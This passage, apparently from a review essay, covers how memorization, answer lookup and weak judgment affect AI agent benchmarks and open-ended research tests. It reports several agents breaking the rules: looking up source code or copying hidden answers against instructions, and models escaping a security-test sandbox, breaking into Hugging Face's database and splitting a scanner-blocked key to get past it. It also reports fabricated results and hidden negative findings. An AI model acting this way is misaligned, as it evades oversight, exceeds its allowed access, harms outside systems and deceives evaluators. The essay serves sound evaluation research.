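Scientific papers allow a simpler check, because a model often can't produce their numerical results without running code or remembering the answer. In ReplicationBench, the astrophysics benchmark, Ye and colleagues stopped the agents from running code and had them submit a best guess for every task. The models guessed between 1.8% and 8.3% of the answers correctly. Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their benchmark, though they warn that these rates are not a strict upper limit.

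A rate below 9% sounds harmless, but none of the models scored above 22% when they could run code.

| Model | Score when it could run code | Correct guesses without running code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% |

GPT-5 clearly gained most of its score by carrying out the replications. The evidence is weaker for o3 and o4-mini, because guessing was at least half as successful for them as carrying out the replication. However, they may have guessed only the easiest answers, which they could also have computed, and Ye and colleagues saw no sign of guessing in their final runs.

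The check can err in both directions. A model that knows astrophysics well might estimate a quantity closely enough to pass without having seen the paper. Another model might remember the paper's method or code but not the resulting number. Because it cannot run anything during the check, it would guess wrongly and appear to remember nothing, even though its memory would help a great deal in an ordinary run.

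### Recalled logic in new code

Agents that rebuild programs rarely seem to copy the original code. Yang and colleagues compared ProgramBench submissions that passed at least 75% of the tests with the original programs. The median submission had 1,173 lines of code in three files, against 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The four models they examined in detail wrote between 10% and 29% as many functions as the human programmers. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), an Alibaba study in which agents rebuild applications with graphical interfaces, the agents' versions were also much smaller than the originals and had more of their code in one place.

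These differences are evidence against wholesale copying. But an agent could still remember an unusual algorithm from the original and write it more compactly, and comparing text or layout would not reveal this.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They used open models with copies saved at different stages of training, and compared a copy that had trained on certain code with an earlier copy that hadn't. Both copies got the opening line of a function, plus up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had to write the rest of the function. A coding agent then ran the original function and both new versions on about ten inputs.

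The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized if the later copy's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs, its text differed substantially from the original, and the earlier copy's version behaved differently. The comparison with the earlier copy separates memory from skill, because a function that any competent model would write the same way would not count as memorized.

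Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. The models memorized 0.3% to 1.0% of functions nearly word for word. Checking only the text would have missed more than 90% of the memorized functions found by running the code.

The earlier copies also show that a text check can easily overstate memorization. On one collection of Python code, the later copy of a 32-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.6% of the functions almost exactly, but the earlier copy already did so for 1.2%. The earlier copy may have been trained on nearly identical code from elsewhere, or the functions may have been routine enough to predict. Without the earlier copy for comparison, all 1.6% would have looked like memorization of that collection.

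These rates are low, but they don't carry over easily to whole programs. The functions had only 10 to 50 lines, and the models were far smaller than those that lead agent benchmarks. Meeus and colleagues found 20% to 70% more functional memorization in the 32-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter version, and they linked memorization to many similar functions in the training data. Larger models and popular programs could therefore produce higher rates. But an agent in ProgramBench doesn't get the opening line of each original function as a prompt, and remembering 3% of a large program's functions would leave nearly all the work to do.

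Developers of closed models don't usually release earlier copies for this kind of comparison, so outside evaluators often use another model to look for signs of recall. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents built AI tools for biology from published papers, sometimes with the full paper and sometimes with only its abstract. They did well with the abstract alone, so they may have been recalling the rest of the paper. A model judge searched the records of 72 attempts for details that the agent could not have got from the material it received. It found clear signs of recall in seven attempts and possible signs in another 17.

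Seventeen of these 24 attempts were on a single task, PMPNN, while the other two tasks had only three and four. The researchers also measured how much of the agents' code matched the original in unbroken runs of at least 25 tokens, and this too varied by task. The match averaged 6.3% for PMPNN when Claude Opus 5 had only the abstract, but never exceeded 0.3% for another task, RFD3. Recall can evidently vary widely within one benchmark, so a low average doesn't mean that every task is free of it.

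The judge's verdicts call for some caution. It flagged 14 of the 36 attempts in which the agent had the full paper and 10 of the 36 in which it didn't. The researchers suggest that some of the details the judge took to be remembered came from the paper the agent had been given. Model judges can also raise many false flags when true matches are rare. In tests by Meeus and colleagues, the best judge recognised 68% of the functions that behaved like the original and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If 20 functions out of 1,000 behaved like the original, such a judge would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 10.

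### MirrorCode's memorization screen

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

If the screen is reliable, the comparison more firmly supports a weaker conclusion, that agents can rebuild programs they don't remember and sometimes fail to rebuild ones they do. A few such successes and failures can't establish how much memory helps. For example, if 10 of the 25 programs showed signs of memorization, and agents rebuilt eight of those 10 and nine of the other 15, they would have rebuilt 80% of the remembered programs and 60% of the rest. This split is hypothetical, but it matches the total of 17 programs with a perfect run and includes both successes without memorization and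 failures despite it.

Program size also complicates the comparison. A model may have memorized widely used and discussed programs best, and these may also be larger than obscure ones. Agents would then fail on some memorized programs because of their size, even if memorization helped. A fair comparison would match memorized and unmemorized programs of similar size and difficulty, which is hard with only 25 programs.

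Epoch AI's screen may also miss some memorization. If it works by prompting models to recite the original code, a program could pass even though the model remembers how it works. Comparing text would have missed over 90% of the functional memorization that Meeus and colleagues found.

Still, Epoch AI is probably right that memory was not the main source of the 56% score. MirrorCode requires a program to match the original on every test, so an agent working from a vague memory would still have to find and fix hundreds of small differences. The 14 hours that Opus 4.7 spent on gotree also look more like building a program than reproducing one from memory. It is much less clear whether memory added two percentage points to the score or 15.

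### Switching the programming language

An agent that succeeds by reciting the original code should do worse when it has to write in another language. Yang and colleagues tested this on ProgramBench, where agents normally choose the language. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored noticeably lower when they could not use the original program's language, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. The other models scored about the same.

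Memory can't explain why the GPT models improved. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are bad at choosing the language that suits them, so the rule may have pushed some towards a better choice. The share of runs using Python rose from 36% to 51%. Language choice may also explain why the Claude models did worse, if they lost a language they write well rather than a text they remembered.

The experiment was also a weak test of whether agents were recalling the original's text, because in exactly half of the ordinary runs they had already chosen a different language from the original's, so the new rule required no change. The experiment did not test whether they were recalling its logic, since a model that remembers an algorithm from a Rust program can write the same algorithm in Python.

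MirrorCode assigns the programming language, so agents can't choose a bad one. Import AI quotes the benchmark's creators as saying that both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400. Gotree was originally written in Go, so the agents can't simply have reproduced the original code from memory when working in the other languages.

Agents on the MirrorCode leaderboard generally write each program in both Go and Ada, but Epoch AI combines the results into one average for each model, so readers can't tell whether agents do worse in Ada. If they do, it may be because they have had far less public Ada code to learn from. A better test would check whether the gap between Go and Ada scores is larger for programs originally written in Go than for programs originally written in other languages. Weaker Ada skills would lower Ada scores on both sets of programs,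 but remembering the original Go code would raise Go scores only on the first set.

### Looking the answer up

Agents with internet access can look up a solution they don't remember. In an early trial of ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.5 used a program's help text to identify the public project it came from, then downloaded the source code. Yang and colleagues then tested how common this was by giving four models unrestricted internet access while still telling them that looking up the source was cheating.

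The researchers flagged a run if at least five of nine model judges found a violation in its record. They flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the three stronger models, looking up source code accounted for 79–95% of the violations. In the rest, the model submitted a thin wrapper around the original program.

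The judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for these three models. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as cheating. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of publicly available components that the original program used, but not the program's own code. Five judges called this a violation and four didn't. On another, it read the original project's public documentation online, which four judges called a violation and five didn't.

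The flagged rates are therefore rough. Sonnet 4.6's 36% is probably the most reliable, because the judges were often nearly unanimous about its runs. They were more divided about Opus 4.6, whose methods were subtler. Banning particular methods didn't work well. When Yang and colleagues prohibited downloads from GitHub, more capable models sometimes got the same code through a package installer. The researchers eventually blocked internet access altogether.

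An agent without internet access can still find the answer if it is in the test environment. Some agents working on SWE-bench Verified looked ahead in a project's version history, found the developers' fix for the bug, and submitted it as their own. The benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole in October 2025. Yang and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of solutions in the 20 most recent submissions had used it, so it can't account for much of those scores.

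In ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues normally hide the key numbers in a paper that would give away the answers. When they left those numbers in, some agents copied them, against instructions, and scored at least 15–20% higher. The agents often did this after several failed attempts at the calculation, so hard tasks are the most likely to produce copied answers. Those are also the tasks whose scores people most want to cite as evidence of ability.

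In July, Import AI described two incidents at OpenAI that show how far agents can go to find an answer. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were working on ExploitGym, a security benchmark, with some of their usual refusals switched off. They broke out of their test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions and broke into its production database to get them. In the other, an unreleased model discovered that other AI systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation system. When a security scanner blocked its access key, the model split the key in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running.

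A score obtained this way doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the benchmark's tasks. But nobody had given the models instructions for breaking into Hugging Face, so evaluators who simply discard such a run as cheating would lose evidence of what the agent can do when it pursues a goal by its own route.

### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a program or paper that appeared after its training cutoff. Comparing its results on older and newer tasks should therefore show how much memorization contributes to its scores, provided that the agent can't look up the answers and the newer tasks are equally hard.

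Neither condition is easy to guarantee, and dates can be misleading. Most of the newer bug reports that Liang and colleagues used were newer than SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, but not necessarily newer than the training data of models released in 2024 and 2025. Some models may have been trained on those reports too, in which case the drop in their scores understates the effect of memory. The drop could also overstate that effect, because the bugs that remain in a mature project may be subtler than the ones its developers have already fixed, which would lower scores on newer reports. The Replica results on older and newer papers had a similar problem, because experiments in newer papers tended to need more computing power.

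Testing two models with different training cutoffs would remove some of this uncertainty. If the newer model is better overall, it should lead on tasks of every age. An unusually large lead on tasks published between the two cutoffs would point to memory, since only the newer model could have seen them in training. Differences in difficulty would matter less because both models would attempt the same tasks.

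Evaluators have plenty of new material for such tests, because ProgramBench's method also works on recent programs. The youngest project in the benchmark was about four months old, but most had been public long before the training cutoff of any model tested. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately, which cost more to make and grade. Epoch AI has kept three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private so that developers can't train on those tasks. Keeping a task private doesn't help if the program's source code was already public and a model learned it in ordinary training.

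Even a new program may closely resemble older ones. A new tool for reading spreadsheet files has to solve much the same problems as dozens of existing tools, and a model can draw on all of them. Drawing on them is ordinary expertise if the next project is another spreadsheet tool, but it will help less with software that has no close predecessor.

Developers can also raise scores on new reproduction tasks by having models practise on old ones. For *RecreationWorld*, Alibaba trained two models on 35,000 records of agents successfully rebuilding applications, after removing any training tasks that duplicated the ones used for evaluation. Both models then did better on ProgramBench, whose tasks were not used in the training. They also improved on benchmarks for making games and operating a computer, with gains of up to 17.9 percentage points across the five benchmarks tested. Practice at rebuilding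 existing software can thus build skills that help with other kinds of tasks, at least those that come with a score.

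## Research questions with no reference answer

An agent cannot have memorized the answer to a question that nobody has answered in public. It also lacks the other help that an existing program or paper provides, so it has to make decisions that somebody else has already made in a reproduction task.

### Choosing a question and knowing when to stop

Sometimes the agent also chooses the question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol a broad area, the use of new technology on problems in society, and left it to find a question, do the study and write the paper. It completed all five runs without research advice from a person. It wrote 77 candidate questions across the runs. Four of the five studies it chose used the same kind of satellite data, even though no run had access to the others. AI reviewers from two other model families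 gave the papers average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

The wording of the instructions also seems to strongly affect which questions agents choose. In earlier trials, Fujimura told agents to work in computer science, and they studied topics such as caches and document retrieval. When a sentence about societal problems replaced that instruction, 14 of the next 15 candidate questions were about society. Other instructions changed at the same time, but a person may still be largely responsible for what looks like the agent's own choice.

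Once it has a question, the agent needs a standard of evidence. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which sets out a grading scheme for physics research, separates four achievements that are easy to confuse: the agent's data contain an important result, the agent presents that result as evidence, it identifies the part that matters, and it explains what that part implies about the physics. An agent replicating a paper can take the last two from the text. On a new question, it can run the right experiment but overlook the result.

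The agent also has to recognise when an approach has failed. Two Replica agents persisted when their networks at first wouldn't learn. With a new question, that persistence could use up the whole budget on an idea that doesn't work, while giving up early could mean missing one that does. It is also hard to know when to stop without a reference answer. Agents in ProgramBench usually stopped too soon even though they could run the original program to look for anything they had missed.

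### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tested these decisions with "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the detector described earlier, which is meant to raise an alarm when a tabular foundation model becomes less accurate on new data. The other was about whether researchers can split a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

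The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set budgets they thought were sufficient. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 for model use and credits for renting graphics processors. It could check its remaining time and money, delegate work to subagents (further copies of the model), and get reviews of its drafts from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

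The authors clearly rejected both papers.

| | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agent tried several of the foundation model's internal signals for the detector. None worked, and the agent concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". In Nguyen's experience, these particular signals don't work, so the agent's observations were probably right and its inference wrong. The agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen found it largely repeated existing methods. This detector scored 0.76 on artificially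 altered data and 0.60 on data that had really changed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the personality paper, the agent studied five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, without a principled reason for choosing them. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. David Africa, who graded the paper, pointed out that this measure might be circular, because the agent had trained the model on text full of such words. Africa did find one result interesting, which was that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave much more widely. Earlier work had shown that training on the harmful answers themselves can have that effect.

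The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of processor time. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the agent found the cause and fixed it. People intervened to repair a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for more readable papers. Before the experiment, nine of 11 coauthors predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

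### Five ways the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' records and identified five recurring failures. One was poor judgment about what makes research publishable. Both agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The detector agent had real tables but altered them artificially, and it tested its method on naturally changing data only at the end. The reviewing subagents were also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright.

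The agents were also uncreative when their ideas had problems. Both experts thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made, including that the personality traits were hand-picked. But the agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. The detector paper got a weak reject in each of its ten rounds of review and revision. Nguyen praised its thorough account of its limitations but gave it the lowest possible score.

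Neither agent started over. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but spent them documenting the negative result. It could have given the question to a subagent that didn't know about the failed attempts. The instructions may have encouraged this failure, because they required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report that it had no worthwhile result.

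Both agents managed their resources badly. The personality agent used just over a third of its budget for model use, and the detector agent used about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. One agent never used a paid review that the researchers had provided. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

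The agents didn't try to disguise their weak results. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or fixation on an early idea, but the records of time and spending don't depend on which explanation is right.

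### What two papers can establish

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. If the agent stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the paper and then restarted the work. This time the agent spent its $3,000 too fast, running out in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments or writing. The agent found a real dataset with natural changes, but it made no new contribution and again reported a negative result.

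The repeat makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw explains everything, but scaffolds in general could still be a large part of the problem. One agent left most of its budget unspent and another ran out of money early. A scaffold that planned spending across the project might have helped both.

Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the coauthors' median estimate was a 30% chance that the agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that were the true chance for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The low scores and the similar failures in the records are stronger evidence than the two rejections.

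The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions to the same questions, so they may have been biased. Africa remarked in passing that the agent's paper missed the point of the original. Bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the reviewing subagents hadn't seen the original papers and made many of the same criticisms. But the subagents never recommended accepting any draft, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised a good one.

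The experiment also didn't include a person working under the same limits. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more processor time than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents in the main runs left resources unused, and that the experts objected to the choice of experiments rather than the number. Their reply is persuasive for the two main runs but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money before it could do much large-scale testing.

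Kirgis and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Ahmed and colleagues that used a related method in the natural sciences. Domain experts compared papers written by AI systems with published originals that the experts had not written. The experts therefore had no personal stake in one solution, but the agents might have seen the originals.

### A hundred tasks, graded by how the agent worked

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for failures on a much larger scale. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks. The agent got a summary of earlier work and the problem it had left open, but not the paper's method or findings. Thirty tasks had a score to improve, while the other 70 had nothing in the environment that measured the agent's progress. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task once, giving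 800 runs that averaged 92 steps.

Fei and colleagues graded how the agents worked instead of whether they reached the published conclusion. Experts read complete runs and compiled a list of 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge then searched the code, data, logs and report from every run for examples. It recorded 12,712 failures, or about 16 per run. These were the most common at each stage:

| Stage | Most common failure | Share of runs |
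|---|---|---|
| Planning | Measuring something easier than what the task asks for | 68.1% |
| Literature search | Searching too narrowly | 54.9% |
| Experiments | Describing a method that the code doesn't carry out | 72.1% |
| Analysis | Drawing a conclusion that the method doesn't support | 77.5% |
| Writing | Overclaiming and hiding negative results | 78.1% |
| Self-review | Finding a serious flaw and leaving the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |

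Only 7.9% of the failures were engineering problems such as crashes and numerical errors, which fits the pattern in the shadow evaluations. As in those evaluations, an agent also failed to act on its own review. Its task was to forecast the energy used for heating and cooling, and its abstract reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%, but the network had barely learned anything (R² = 0.076). The agent noticed this and called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its review. It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison in one line of code, but it did neither.

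The 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks. The judge agreed well overall with experts on the 50 runs they had also labelled (κ = 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group of failures that includes this one, because these failures are harder to identify from the files. They also didn't run the judge on research by people, who overclaim too, so we can't tell from the rates how much worse agents are.

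Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the scaffolds because the same failures recurred in all eight model-scaffold combinations. Their design can't separate the effects of the two very well, because six of the combinations used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and each model appeared in only one combination. All the scaffolds also let an agent submit a report that it had rejected in its own review. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could block such a report until the agent fixed the flaw or withdrew the claim, but they didn't test this.

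Stronger models clearly fabricated results less often. The judge found invented results in three of Claude Opus 4.8's 100 runs, compared with 36 of Qwen 3.7 Max's. The difference in total failures was much smaller, at about 14 per run for Opus and 18 for Qwen.

Having a score didn't guarantee sound research either. In one of the 30 scored tasks, an agent was supposed to learn from examples how to predict an equation's solutions. Instead, it found the exact solution in the task's instructions and submitted that without opening the training data. Fei and colleagues don't compare failure rates between the two groups of tasks because the tasks cover subjects that are too different, so the study can't show how much a score helps.

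### Two newer tests

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, October 2026) reports a test that covers more questions than the shadow evaluations but still involves experts. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work, along with conditions an acceptable paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

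This test is strict because it requires every condition, but that can't explain why 114 of the papers in Welleck's study (84%) failed an integrity check. Most often, the agent had claimed work it hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents in the shadow evaluations reported their work more honestly, perhaps partly because the main agent had instructions to check its subagents. If so, better instructions can prevent much false reporting without making the research much better.

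The lack of a score may not be the only obstacle. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. The goal was measurable, but the agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. This early version of the test uses a single technique, so the result may not hold for others. It still suggests that dividing tasks into those with and without a score is too simple, because agents can also struggle to reach a measurable goal when they have to find a new method.

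### Papers accepted by peer reviewers

Some developers have submitted agent-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. Sakana AI sent three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Later that year, Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi into the main programme. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers.

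These cases show that AI systems can do much of the work on a paper that reviewers will accept. They don't show how often. Sakana's researchers chose the most promising outputs to submit, and a developer can send in many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has an independent chance p of acceptance, the chance that at least one of n papers gets in is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three papers has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and one who submits ten has an 89% chance. Workshops are also easier to get into than main conferences. Fujimura puts typical acceptance rates at about 70% for workshops and 25–30% for the main programmes of top conferences.

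Review decisions are also partly luck. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers have a few hours, aren't expected to check every detail, and rarely see what happened during an AI system's run. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 38% came with the records or settings needed to reproduce a run, and 38% came with an account of how the developers had checked that the results were new.

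Earlier studies of research ideas found a similar problem. In 2024, experts judged ideas written by language models more novel than those of human researchers, though slightly less feasible. According to Fujimura, the advantage disappeared when researchers carried out such ideas in a 2025 study. The models in those studies are now old, but in the shadow evaluations the experts likewise liked the agents' first hypotheses and rejected the research that followed.

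### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think most tests of progress towards such automation measure the kind of work on which agents are already improving fastest.

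The argument for why this matters is in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay accompanying the shadow evaluations. It relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If agents did half the work of AI research 100 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go only about twice as fast. If they did 90% of the work that fast, research would go about nine times as fast. The conclusion depends heavily on how much of AI research is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

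The shadow evaluations are evidence of a gap, but they can't show that it is growing, because that would take repeated measurements of both kinds of work and these evaluations were the first. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research. In November, Kapoor and colleagues still cited only the original results. Several of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study.

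Gusev and Bernal Neira make the strongest case on the other side. They warn against generalising from one model's limits and argue that evidence of an ability stays valid, because later models usually keep it. They gave groups of agents a field or topic, access to its literature, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but supplied no ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed to produce a useful detector.

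This is good evidence that agents can choose their own problems and keep working on them, but weaker evidence about the quality of the research. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months, and they don't claim that everything is correct or new. Much of the work was theoretical, so the agents could often test a result by proof or computation. The results of the two experiments may therefore be compatible, with GPT-5.6 Sol making progress where it could check its own results and failing where it had to judge whether its evidence was good enough.

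Some experts say that a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve part of the problem, according to a Nature news report that Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reprints in Chinese. Fujimura offers some support for this. In the Fujimura runs, a separate model reran each study from its records and criticised the draft, and the agent fully or partly adopted all 40 criticisms. In one case, tests with scrambled data had produced effects as large as those from the real data, but the draft still presented the effect as a finding. After the review, the agent rewrote the paper to say that the study had not established the effect. This is a much better response than adding another caveat, but the agent was also a newer model, so the scaffold may not explain all of the improvement. The final papers still scored low on novelty.

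To test fairly whether the gap is closing, researchers would need to give newer models and better scaffolds the same questions. That is already difficult because the original personality paper is now public and could contaminate a new test. Researchers will need new unpublished papers for each round, and a better score could then mean either that the agents had improved or that the questions were easier. They will also need many more than two papers per round to measure the trend. METR's researchers face a related problem in their own tests. Their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

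## New results that a machine can check

Between September and December 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, exploited browser flaws from the previous three months, and broke into a simulated company network that had no planted way in. None of these tasks had a reference answer, so agents that could only do well by copying should have failed them all. But people could confirm each success without knowing the answer in advance.

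### Searching without an answer key

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

This makes it worthwhile to attempt a problem thousands of times. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. If 10,000 agents try independently, there is about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. But nearly all the other attempts will produce wrong answers, and somebody has to find the right one among them. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and f is the chance that a judge accepts a wrong one, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

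p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 1 in 5,000 answers is right, a judge who accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones will approve about 50 wrong answers for every right one. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, every answer it accepts is right.

Checked proofs are therefore stronger evidence than agent-written papers that pass peer review, because no number of attempts can make a false theorem pass.

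A checker also helps within a single attempt. If an argument has 200 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole argument is right only about 13% of the time. An agent that checks each step can redo the faulty ones before building on them, much as an agent in MirrorCode can fix its program test by test. However, Lean helps less than an oracle, because it shows an agent which step fails but not what a correct proof looks like or whether one exists.

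### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the problems that AI systems settled in October concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula has n true-or-false variables and many clauses that each involve three of them, and every clause must be satisfied. Trying every choice of values takes up to 2^n steps, and better methods reduce the exponent. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that this improvement has a limit, so that for some fixed δ above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarises it as the claim that the worst-case time is exponential. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

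Anthropic and OpenAI announced refutations of the hypothesis within about a day of each other. In the title of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), o(n) means a quantity that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The hypothesis ruled out an algorithm with such an exponent. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). As n grows, this exponent becomes a smaller share of n, though extremely slowly.

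Anthropic reports that an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Its researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the proof has a Lean version. Anthropic doesn't say who or what chose the problem, but theorists had already defined it precisely and shown why it mattered, so the model didn't need to recognise a good question or decide what would count as an answer.

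People also had to work out what the systems had produced. The site hosting Anthropic's paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's own manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

In an early analysis, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the algorithm has no practical use, but the hypothesis is still false because it concerns inputs of every size. Szeider also confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. Lean can't check whether a theorem is useful or whether it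 is the one people meant.

### Improved records and unreported failures

AI systems have also improved results that mathematicians had been refining for years. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped to lower it to 186, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had not changed for over 80 years. Earlier papers supplied methods and a number to beat, as the published scores do in NatureBench, but they did not contain the new answers. OpenAI says only that the model "helped" with the small gaps, so it is unclear how much of that work the model did.

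*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released. Mathematicians advising the company called this "the beginning, not the completion". As with papers sent to conferences, we can't tell from the number of successes how many problems the model attempted, or how likely it is to solve the next one somebody picks.

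### Navier–Stokes and the question of exposure

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to Quanta Magazine, a basic open question was whether their solutions always behave well or whether a tiny part of the fluid can begin to flow infinitely fast. OpenAI announced on September 8 that an internal model had proved that such a singularity can form in three dimensions. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

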